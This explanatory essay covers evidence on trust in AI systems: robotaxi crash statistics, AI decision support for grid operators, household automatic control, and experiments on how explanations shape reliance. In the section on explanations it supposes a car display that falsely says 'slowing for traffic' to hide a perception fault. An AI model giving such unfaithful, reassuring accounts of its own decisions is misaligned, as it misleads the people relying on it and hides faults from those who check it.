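The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or texting. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver needs a different comparison, but Waymo says there are no public data for one. David Zipper of MIT similarly wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer vehicles don't explain its advantage.

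All of Waymo's published comparisons leave out freeways, where its cars have driven much less. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 5 November, three of its cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). It had already withdrawn from freeways in May over construction sites. A passenger who trusted Waymo in town but not on freeways would have been about right.

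### Rising crash counts in Los Angeles

A growing fleet can have more crashes every year while becoming safer. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to the time of the analysis. But Waymo's crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than 6 in 2026. Part of that fall may come from a 2025 change in the federal rules, which raised the amount of damage that makes a crash reportable.

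Most of the Los Angeles crashes were minor. Just over 80% of those in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and the Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 186. These counts don't include a comparison with human drivers, so they can't show whether a Waymo is safer than the cars around it. Waymo does make that comparison for serious injuries, saying its cars had no such crashes in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had 11. The experts the newspaper consulted thought the cars were probably safer than people in the conditions where they now operate, but noted that these include mild weather. Sceptics added that companies have a reason to under-report.

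### Tesla's much shorter record

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, with a human safety monitor in each car. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes there, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

The news site Electrek produced the widely repeated claim that Tesla's robotaxis crash about four times as often as human drivers. Boshouwers sets out the calculation in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*. The robotaxis had nine crashes in 500,000 miles between June and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. Human drivers have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, and Electrek estimated that including unreported crashes would raise the rate to one every 200,000 miles.

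The human figure looks too low. It is close to the national number of crashes divided by the miles driven, about 1.9 per million, and that total counts a collision between two cars only once. A company's record counts every crash that any of its cars is in. Waymo, which warns against this mistake on its website, puts the matching human figure at 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had four or five crashes over Tesla's distance, so Tesla's crash rate is about twice the human rate instead of four times. With only nine crashes, chance could account for some of the remaining difference. On the other hand, the safety monitors presumably prevented some crashes, which makes the software look safer than it is.

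Tesla's later figures are much more favourable. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), the company reported 3.1 million miles without an injury between January and October 2026, with no supervisor in the car. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. If that estimate is fair, luck is a very unlikely explanation, since cars that had injury crashes as often as human drivers would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of having none.

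Comparing Tesla's driverless cars with human drivers may not be fair, because the cars mostly keep to limited areas at low speeds, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026), which summarises a later Electrek analysis. In 43 crash reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph. Human drivers who never exceeded 29 mph would also injure fewer people. Outsiders can't examine many of the crashes, because federal rules allow Tesla to withhold the descriptions as confidential business information (Fortune, 2026).

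### How many miles it takes to count deaths

Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that a short record says almost nothing about them. Suppose a fleet's cars have fatal crashes independently of one another, at a rate of r deaths per mile. The chance of driving N miles without a death is

e^(−rN).

If the true death rate is r per mile, the probability of driving N miles without a death is about e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. After N miles without a death, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N.

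In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, this was a strong argument that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before launch.

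Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of that distance at the end of June 2026 and drives millions of miles a week, so it must have covered the rest soon afterwards. Tesla's 3.1 million miles are too few to rule out a death rate almost 90 times that of human drivers.

The 275 million figure assumes that nobody dies, but the Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos. One was a pile-up in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo. In Arizona, a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo, and in Dallas, a pedestrian died in a crash. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. If these deaths count anyway, the distance required grows quickly.

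| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to match 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/N | 711 million |

Counting all three biases the comparison against Waymo, as Electrek's did against Tesla, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. Leaving all three out would favour Waymo too much, since the national rate includes deaths in crashes that one of the drivers did nothing to cause. Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

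Serious injuries are a better guide for now, because they are common enough to count. Even if Waymo was lucky to have only 3 serious-injury crashes, its true rate is very likely at least 85% below the human benchmark. Cars that so rarely injure anyone seriously are unlikely to kill more people than human drivers do, though a rare kind of failure could still cause many deaths at once. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The software would change many times over that distance, and an update can introduce a new fault, as Waymo's did with school buses.

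### Algorithm aversion

If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, their crash record doesn't explain why so few people want to ride in them. A possible explanation from psychology is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's judgement in favour of a less accurate human one.

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). In most of their experiments, participants and a statistical model both forecast how well MBA students would do, based on their applications. Participants first saw the results of the model's forecasts, their own, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would decide their bonus. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if it had beaten the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

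Later work limits this finding. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and that allowing a very small adjustment worked nearly as well as allowing a large one. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite of aversion. People estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph, for example, gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, which helps reconcile this result with the earlier finding of aversion.

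These findings apply only loosely to robotaxis. Forecasts are nearly always visibly wrong, but most robotaxi rides end without any visible error, so riding in one should damage trust less than watching the MBA model did. People who have never ridden in one know the cars mainly from the news, which reports the failures of a whole fleet and very few of its ordinary trips, so they may see far more errors than any passenger does. Control could also matter. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four people wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and riders wanted this about as much as everyone else. But people supervise Level 2 cars badly, so giving passengers a steering wheel might make robotaxis less safe. Letting them choose the route might be enough to reassure some of them, although the 2018 experiments involved only forecasts and small payments, with nobody's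 life at risk.

### The cost of waiting

Kalra and Groves (2017), also of RAND, argued in *The Enemy of Good* that waiting for nearly perfect vehicles leads to more deaths. They modelled many possible futures and compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting rarely saved more lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional American deaths over several decades. Part of their reasoning is that experience from cars on the road helps make later versions safer.

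Using automated cars early could save lives mainly by making better ones available sooner. Suppose human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year, and automated cars could take over 10% of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 people a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600. If the safer cars will arrive in ten years regardless, using the less safe ones until then saves 4,000 people. If early use brings the safer cars forward by five years, it saves 20,000 people over the same ten years.

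The obvious weakness is that these benefits depend on a forecast. Suppose a terrible crash in the first year turns the public against the technology, takes the cars off the road and delays the better ones by five years. Early use would then save 400 lives but lead to 18,000 more deaths. With these numbers, a 19% chance of such a backlash would be enough to cancel the expected benefit if early use does not speed up progress. Part of this dispute is out of date because Waymo's cars are already far more than 10% safer than human drivers on city streets. The argument still applies to companies with weaker safety records, and to driving on freeways and in snow.

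Another objection is that robotaxis may put people at risk who didn't choose to ride in one, such as a cyclist in the next lane. Only 22% of the people Batur and Pendyala surveyed felt comfortable walking or cycling near one, and three in four thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. In California, the state decides where robotaxis may expand. "We didn't even know when the robotaxis were coming," a San Diego councillor told the Los Angeles Times. People outside the car seem to benefit on average, since Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists. But a city can reasonably want to be consulted even about a change that will probably benefit it.

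Distrust is easiest to defend when only the maker has the data. US companies must report their driverless cars' crashes but not the miles they drive, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its mileage, so nobody outside Zoox can say how often its cars crash per mile. Companies have also hidden information from regulators, as Cruise did when it left out of its report that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Someone who refuses to ride with a company until it publishes its mileage may be underestimating a very safe car, but IIHS's researchers needed the same figure and could not get it.

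## Trust in AI among grid operators and households

Grid operators can catch a mistake more easily than drivers or robotaxi passengers because they usually have minutes or hours to decide. Even if they do not know why a program recommended an action, they can test it in a power-flow simulation, which calculates how much power each line would carry. Households that let software run their heating or charge their car cannot test its decisions this way.

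### Checking a switching action

Suppose a windy region sends power to the main grid along two routes, one through a northern substation and one through a southern substation. A link line joins the substations. Each route has two sections, one with twice the reactance (opposition to alternating current) of the other. The low-reactance section is nearer the wind farms on the northern route and nearer the main grid on the southern route. The link also has low reactance. Every line can carry at most 170 megawatts (MW).

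More power flows through the low-reactance sections, and some of it crosses between the routes over the link. When the wind farms produce 280 MW, the two busiest sections carry 168 MW each, just under the limit. The forecast for the next hour is 300 MW, which would push them to 180 MW. The AI proposes opening the link, and this works in the simulation. An operator might still be suspicious, since taking a line out of service seems unlikely to relieve congestion.

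| Line | Flow at 300 MW, link closed | Flow at 300 MW, link open |
|---|---|---|
| Wind farms to northern substation | 180 | 150 |
| Northern substation to main grid | 120 | 150 |
| Wind farms to southern substation | 120 | 150 |
| Southern substation to main grid | 180 | 150 |
| Link | 60 | 0 |

Without the link, the two routes have the same total reactance and share the power equally. The alternative would be to cut the wind farms' output by about 17 MW.

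The operator then runs more simulations to check the plan against the N-1 rule, under which a grid should normally be able to lose any one line or generator without overloading the rest. With the link open, losing one route would send all 300 MW down the other. But if an automatic scheme cuts the wind farms to 160 MW as soon as a line fails, the remaining route can carry the power, so the operator approves the plan.

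*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant for grid operators. An agent originally trained to run a grid by itself proposes an action, and the software applies it to a simulated grid and shows the operator the result. This check would be the same if a colleague had suggested the action, because it doesn't depend on how the action was chosen. Recommendations take less than three seconds, which leaves the operator nearly all the available time to judge them.

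### What the simulation cannot catch

A simulation shows what would happen if the operator's data about the grid were correct. In the example, opening the link works only up to 340 MW of wind. If the forecast is wrong and the wind farms produce 360 MW, all four sections will be overloaded instead of two. If the automatic scheme is out of order, the plan breaks the N-1 rule, even though it passed in the simulation. And if the AI and the simulator use data from the same faulty sensor, the AI's mistake will pass the check.

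An ordinary power-flow simulation misses some dangers. It calculates the flows after the grid has settled, so it would not show the oscillations that contributed to the Iberian blackout of 2025. Other simulations can show them, but they take longer. *AINETUS*, Bessa's presentation of an open-source assistant for control rooms, describes physics-based tools as robust but sometimes too slow for real-time switching decisions, and weak when operators can observe only part of the grid.

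A plan can also pass the check without being the best one available. The operator tests only the plan on the screen and may never learn that the AI overlooked a safer one. Worse, the AI may miss a problem and propose no plan, which leaves the operator with nothing to check.

How well an operator can check a plan depends on the time left. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports two sessions at the Dutch-German transmission system operator TenneT in which operators explained their reasoning aloud. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time but uncertain forecasts. Closer to real time, the forecasts improve but there is less time to check. Operators therefore rarely get to check a plan carefully against good data. In one of the paper's future scenarios, a line has just failed and the operator gives the AI less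 than five minutes to find a remedy.

### The alarm failure of 14 August 2003

The North American blackout of 2003 shows how much harm an undetected fault in a control room can do, even when the staff are trained and have time to act. The official US-Canadian task force described the sequence of events in its 2004 final report.

At 14:14, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room in Ohio stopped working. Neither the operators nor the company's computer staff noticed. At 14:27 a high-voltage line briefly disconnected, and five minutes later a neighbouring utility phoned to ask about it, but FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm. The server that ran the alarms failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. Computer staff restarted the system without checking with the operators that the alarms were working again.

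Then the three lines touched trees and disconnected, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. At 16:05 another major line overloaded and disconnected, which set off the cascade. By 16:13 the cascade was largely over, and the grid had lost 61,800 MW of demand in an area where about 50 million people lived. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05 could have prevented the wider blackout.

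The operators therefore had almost two hours to act after the alarms failed, and a full hour after the first of the three lines went down. They didn't use that time because they took the silence to mean that the grid was normal. That was usually a sound inference, but the alarms were also silent when the system was broken. A test alarm every few minutes would have let the operators detect the failure, whereas an explanation of how the alarm software worked would not.

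A simulation might not have warned the operators either. The first power line to fail was carrying only 44% of its rated limit, and it failed because the trees beneath it had grown too tall. A simulator using the official limits would have shown it as safe. The organisation overseeing the region's grid reliability had software for this kind of analysis, but it was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04.

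### GridOptions at TenneT

TenneT's GridOptions addresses one of these weaknesses, the plan that the operator never sees. When it forecasts congestion, it offers several switching plans instead of one. It finds them through quality-diversity optimisation, which searches for good plans that differ from one another. The operator can compare how well each plan relieves the overloaded lines and how complicated it is to carry out. One plan might need a single switching action and leave the busiest line at 88% of its limit, while another needs three actions and leaves it at 80%.

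In a proposal called evaluative AI, software gives people evidence for and against several options and leaves the judgement to them. An operator who receives a single recommendation can accept or reject it without much thought, but choosing among four plans requires some comparison. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, say that this approach reduces both over- and under-reliance, which is plausible but was not tested in their study.

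All eight senior operators who use GridOptions answered a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks in TenneT's control room. Four completed every task without help, two had a question about the last tasks, and two needed help more often. The average trust score was 69.2 out of 100, which Viebahn and colleagues call moderate. Three of the eight then used the tool freely, rating its usability at 91.7 out of 100 and its workload at zero.

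The higher usability score may not mean that the operators found the tool easier to use than to trust, because the two scores come from different questionnaires and different numbers of people. Two of the three people who rated usability were also chosen because they had done especially well on the tasks. The trust questionnaire also asked about AI decision tools in general, with which the operators had little experience. The trust score of 69.2 may therefore partly reflect their opinion of AI rather than of GridOptions.

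The study also cannot show whether 69.2 was too high or too low, because none of the trials included a poor plan. An operator who examined every plan closely and one who simply approved the first one shown could have had the same results. A better test would include a plan that relieves the forecast overload but breaks the N-1 rule, and count how many operators noticed.

The last step in using GridOptions is to open a drawing of the substation and see exactly which switches the plan would change. Operators sometimes skipped this step because they already knew the actions, which was probably reasonable. But people also skip steps when they become complacent, and a study in which every plan is good can't distinguish complacency from expertise.

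Leyli-abadi and colleagues, whose team includes GridOptions' lead developer, write that the tool still lacks estimates of its own uncertainty, which they consider necessary for adequate trust. They would also like operators to be able to compare their own plans with the tool's and to be alerted when it recommends something it has never recommended before. The alert seems especially useful because it would draw operators' attention to the plans where past experience helps least.

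### Other experiments with operators

Project descriptions often attribute slow adoption to operators' distrust. According to one EU-funded project's description on CORDIS, the EU's research database, AI remains underused because planners and operators are reluctant to adopt methods they cannot fully understand or trust. The experiments are too small to confirm this, and one of them suggests the reluctance may be sensible.

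*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) tested a neural network called ACAT that recommends how to fix problems found by an N-1 analysis. The study had one participant and took place in a realistic control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The participant was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities. He solved each problem once with ACAT's recommendations and once without, on different days.

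He often ignored the recommendations and used the operations manual and his own knowledge instead. He was slightly faster without ACAT, though the difference was too small to be meaningful. His heartbeat suggested that his mental effort rose a little earlier with ACAT, perhaps because he was examining advice he distrusted. In most scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the standard procedures.

The operator had good reasons for what looks like disuse. ACAT identified equipment by number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation. Its recommendations also departed from normal operating practice. Wenskovitch and colleagues found serious limitations in the tool and suggest that making it more transparent may not be enough to build trust unless it also performs better. With only one participant, this finding is tentative, but it counts against the argument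 that transparency cures undertrust, since people who can see a tool's weaknesses clearly should trust it less.

Larger trials may come from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity, railways and air traffic that runs until March 2027. TenneT and the French operator RTE are partners. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, which covers the project up to September 2025, describes an evaluation plan with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, including simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures. Researchers will measure the trust and workload of operators working with the AI. Combining these scenarios and measurements could fill the gap in the GridOptions study, provided that the AI sometimes gives bad advice and the operators don't know when. The report has no results from operators yet.

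The project's software already includes a program that tries to predict when an AI agent is about to fail. This continues earlier work such as *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), a competition that scored agents partly on the warnings they gave. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, the energy software foundation LF Energy now hosts the project's assistant, so other grid companies can try it.

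### Assistants based on language models

Some newer assistants use a language model, the technology behind chatbots. An engineer can type a question about what happens if a particular line fails and read the answer in ordinary sentences. This makes the software much easier to use, but a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one.

*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten language models on 200 questions about power systems, without a calculator or other tools. The models answered 39% correctly overall, and the best of them, GPT-5.4, answered 73.5%. They did worst at identifying which equipment would exceed its limits, which is what an operator most needs to know before approving a switching plan. On those questions, the models answered 22% correctly overall, and GPT-5.4 answered 62.5%.

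The models correctly handled only 41% of the questions that left out necessary information, compared with 78% of a similar set that could be answered. A person who gets a confident answer to an unanswerable question has no reason to trust it less than any other answer.

Chowdhury and colleagues did not test the newest models, which would probably score higher. Still, there is little reason to have a language model calculate power flows itself. Engineers already have solvers, programs that calculate the flows from the equations of physics, and most developers now connect the model to one. The model turns the engineer's request into instructions for the solver, the solver calculates the flows, and the model describes the result. In an example from *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026), a model answering from memory gets a network's energy losses wrong, while the same question sent through a solver produces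 the right figure.

The solver also helped in a larger test, in which Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a separate set of 40 problems about where to connect small generators to a local network. GPT-5.4 found the best arrangement in 20% of them on its own, and in 70% when it could propose locations, see the solver's results and try again over five rounds.

However, much of that improvement may have come from the solver. A simple rule that ranked locations by nearby demand, combined with the same solver, found the best arrangement in 55% of cases. It took a fraction of a second, while GPT-5.4 typically needed more than seven minutes. But GPT-5.4's choices were on average only 3% worse than the best arrangement, compared with 22% for the rule.

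The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) argues that this design makes correctness depend on the whole system instead of the language model alone. That is an improvement, but the likely error is now harder to notice, because the model still selects what to calculate. If an engineer asks about a winter evening and the model loads the data for a summer afternoon, the solver will return accurate numbers for the wrong day.

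Language models sometimes choose the wrong calculation. In *Grid-Mind*, Shamseldein (2026) built an assistant that assesses whether the grid can take a new power station or large consumer at a given point. The language model chose the right tool for 42 of 50 test requests (84%). Shamseldein's safeguards include sending questions about maximum capacity straight to a simulation, asking for missing details instead of letting the model guess them, and attaching a warning to answers whose numbers don't appear to come from a calculation.

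RTE is developing a similar link between language models and its simulator. According to *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, the system can export a study as a short program that an engineer can read and run again without the language model. This is a good kind of transparency, since the engineer can check which data the study used and which lines it tested. But a large grid produces more results than a language model can take in, so the software filters them first. This creates a new risk, because a mistake in the filter could leave a real problem out of the summary. Engineers can ask for the full results, but they would need a reason to look.

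In early tests, RTE's assistant completed multi-step N-1 studies on full-size grids. RTE plans to study how its staff use it, but there is no evidence yet on whether they trust it too much or too little. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, warn that such assistants' errors can accumulate over many steps. An operator can check one switching action in a few minutes, but checking a chain of twenty steps could take as long as doing the study by hand.

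### Households and automatic control

Most people plug in a kettle and expect it to work without ever deciding to trust the power grid. The sociologists Büscher and Sumpf (2015), in *“Trust” and “confidence” as socio-technical problems in the transformation of energy systems*, call this confidence, and reserve the word trust for cases where someone makes a choice and accepts its risks. When the power fails, people blame the electricity company, but someone who lets a supplier's software decide when to charge their car and finds the battery half empty in the morning may also blame themselves for signing up.

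Wind and solar output varies with the weather, so grid companies would like households to let software adjust their demand to match, for instance by turning down the heating or pausing a car charger. Büscher and Sumpf point out that households have to decide whether to hand over this control, so they would need to trust a system in which they previously only had confidence. This argument about households is theoretical, based on documents and interviews with eight experts from the German energy sector rather than on measurements of households.

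They also distinguish a lack of trust from distrust. People who lack trust in a system never enrol, while people who distrust it act against it. Protesters in the Netherlands and California did this when companies began installing smart meters, which record a home's electricity use in detail. Some feared for their privacy, since the readings can reveal what people do at home. A more accurate control program would not reassure them, because they object to what the company might do with the data.

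What people could lose depends on which device is being controlled. A well-insulated house cools slowly, so its occupants may not notice if the heating stops for half an hour. A delayed washing machine is a small nuisance. A car that isn't charged by seven in the morning could make someone miss a day's work, so a driver may reasonably refuse a charging program that is right 99% of the time unless it guarantees a minimum charge.

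Being able to override the software also matters to households. On 30 August 2022, during a power shortage in Colorado, the utility Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of about 22,000 customers for several hours on a hot afternoon, according to the television station Denver7. The customers had joined a scheme that paid them $100 to enrol and $25 a year to let Xcel adjust their air conditioning. This was the first time in the scheme's six years that they could not override the adjustment. The rules allowed Xcel to prevent overrides in an emergency, but many customers had evidently not expected this, having accepted automatic control on the understanding that they could refuse it.

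An override is poor evidence of distrust, just as refusing a robotaxi ride is. Someone who turns the air conditioning back on may have decided that $25 a year is too little for enduring a hot afternoon with a sick child at home. Explaining the utility's algorithm would not address that reason, and a larger payment or a smaller temperature change would probably do more to prevent overrides.

Whether households override together matters more to the grid than how many do. Suppose 100,000 homes can each cut their demand by 1 kilowatt, and each has a 15% chance of overriding on a given afternoon. If they decide independently, the total reduction will almost always be within half a megawatt of 85 MW, and operators can plan on it as they would on a power station. But if an alarming news story leads half of the homes to override on the same day, the reduction falls to 50 MW, perhaps during the shortage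 it was meant to cover. Büscher and Sumpf warn about this kind of collective reaction. A utility can prevent mass overrides by removing the override option, as Xcel did for an afternoon, but it may then have fewer homes enrolled the following summer.

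## What explanations do to trust

A utility that locks a customer's thermostat can explain that decision, by saying that demand was about to exceed supply, or it can describe how well the scheme performs and what it is for. Research on explainable AI mostly concerns explanations of single decisions, such as a dashboard message that the car is braking for a pedestrian.

An explanation can raise trust, improve calibration or be faithful, and it can do any one of these without the others. A faithful explanation states what actually produced the decision, not just a plausible reason for it. Suppose a car brakes because its software has mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian. If the display reads "slowing for traffic", passengers will probably feel reassured, but the message is false and hides a fault. The faithful message, "braking for a pedestrian", will probably lower their trust because they can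 see that the road is empty. Trust should fall in this case, but a researcher who measured only trust would rate the false message as the better one.

### "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead"

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports an early experiment in which 64 students drove a simulated car that braked by itself when a collision was imminent. About a second before it braked, a voice told one group what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another group why ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third group both. A fourth group heard nothing.

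The students did the steering, so the messages could affect how well they drove. Those who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, against 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. For students who did not hear "Car is braking", hearing the reason made no difference. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only what the car was doing made drivers feel that it was in charge, so they became passive. Students who heard a reason also rated the car about 14% higher on adjectives such as "helpful" and "reliable".

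This evidence is thin, with 16 drivers in each group. The researchers compared six measures of safe driving, and only this one differed significantly. They also report that drivers who heard both parts felt the most negative, but that finding is best left aside because they describe higher scores as more positive and then give a higher score for the group they call least positive.

Timing may matter as well. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that explanations increased trust only if the car gave them before it acted, according to DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*. An early explanation lets people check it against the road, though it may also just spare them a surprise. Neither this finding nor the Stanford one concerns calibration. The car in the Stanford simulator braked to avoid collisions, so the students had no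 bad decisions to catch.

### Wrong explanations of good driving

In *What Did My Car Say?* (2025), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues separated the quality of an explanation from the quality of the driving. Their 232 participants watched short simulated videos of an automated car and rated it after each one. Each participant saw nine situations in three versions, with the car driving identically and correctly in all three and only its explanation changing. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, one version wrongly said that a cyclist was crossing. In the worst version, the car also wrongly said that it was merging right.

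| Measure | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Participants' confidence in the driving fell when the car's explanations were wrong, even though the driving had not changed. This surprised Kaufman and colleagues, but the participants' reaction may have been reasonable. A car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have misperceived the scene, and the same mistake could matter at the next junction. Confidence fell further, by about 0.45 points, when acting on the wrong explanation would have caused a crash.

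Whether the participants were right depends on what produces the explanations. A wrong explanation is evidence about the driving if it comes from the system that drives the car, but it may be evidence only about the explanations if a separate program writes them. Passengers have no way to tell which of these their car uses.

The experiment had no version without explanations, so it can't show that an accurate explanation is better than none. Participants also saw the same situation three times with different wording, and some may have guessed what the researchers were testing. A side result fits the reliance rule given earlier. People were less willing to rely on the car in situations they considered more dangerous, where a failure would do more harm, and more willing in situations they considered harder to drive, where they were less likely to succeed themselves.

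In a smaller study, *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) gave 39 people three simulated rides in a virtual-reality headset. On one ride the explanations were deliberately vague. The car called every pedestrian a "road user" and every traffic light a "traffic sign", which concealed any errors its perception software made. On the other two rides the explanations were detailed, but some contained errors, such as calling a car a van. One ride had errors in 1 of 22 explanations and the other in 12 of 24. The errors never affected the driving.

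Average anxiety, on a seven-point scale, was 2.81 on the vague ride, 2.79 on the detailed ride with one error and 3.93 on the detailed ride with twelve. Perceived safety did not differ significantly between the vague ride and either of the detailed ones. Vague wording therefore kept passengers about as calm as detailed wording with one error, but it would probably have kept them just as calm if the perception software had been much worse. Such trust is unwarranted by the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, because it would not change if the system did.

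One passenger on the ride with twelve errors wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking the car's decisions. Such checking is of little use in a robotaxi, where the passenger can do very little about a bad decision, but drivers of Level 2 cars are instructed to do it in the manual. The same explanation could therefore be a nuisance in a robotaxi but improve safety in a Level 2 car.

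### Explanations and wrong advice

The cars in these experiments always drove well, so the results can't show whether explanations help people catch a bad decision. Studies of AI advice can, because the researchers decide when the advice is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Someone relies appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

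Explanations often fail to help people reject incorrect recommendations. In an experiment reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants overrode 35.1% of incorrect recommendations on average across all the versions tested, but only 29.1% when the system supported its recommendation with a predicted outcome. With this explanation, they also followed correct recommendations slightly more often, so it seems to have made them more likely to accept recommendations in general.

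*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tests calibration more directly. The AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. Some participants received only its overall recommendation, while others also received an explanation in words and a separate verdict for each kind of input the AI had used.

| | Recommendation only | With explanation and separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
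| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Relied appropriately, all trials | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The improvement in the last row comes almost entirely from people following the AI more often, which helped because most of its advice was correct. They became only slightly better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The gap between how often they followed each was 11.6 percentage points without the extra information and 12.8 with it.

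Whether the extra information helps overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In 100 trials, it led people to follow about 7.2 more pieces of correct advice and 2.1 more pieces of wrong advice. The richer display therefore does more harm than good if following wrong advice is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. That is easily the case on a road, where rejecting correct advice may mean a needless touch of the brakes and following wrong advice may mean a collision. Explanations were only part of the richer display, though. With explanations alone, 63.9% of choices were appropriate.

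Fluent advice can have this effect even without an explanation. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer, although most of the advice was wrong. They also became more confident. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right. Explanations also need little content to reassure people. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones.

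Kaufman and colleagues note that explanations reduced over-reliance in some studies and increased it in others. This is probably because some explanations make advice easier to check, while others only make it sound better. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier studies in which it also helped to ask people to decide before they saw the explanation. The paper's own experiment did not show this benefit. It used contrastive explanations, which describe why the AI chose one option over another. When the AI's choice was wrong, the alternative it mentioned was even worse, so people picked the better of two poor options. The same could happen to a grid operator comparing switching plans in GridOptions if the tool had overlooked the good ones.

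### Changing a model's reasons

People can report whether an explanation reassured them, but not whether it was faithful to what happened inside the machine. Researchers can test faithfulness in vision-language-action models, which write out a reason before they output a path. If the reason contributes to the path, changing the reason should change the path.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tried this at KAIST, a South Korean university, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They tested AutoVLA, ORION and two NVIDIA models, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. The NVIDIA models share a design, but the later one also had reinforcement learning after its initial training.

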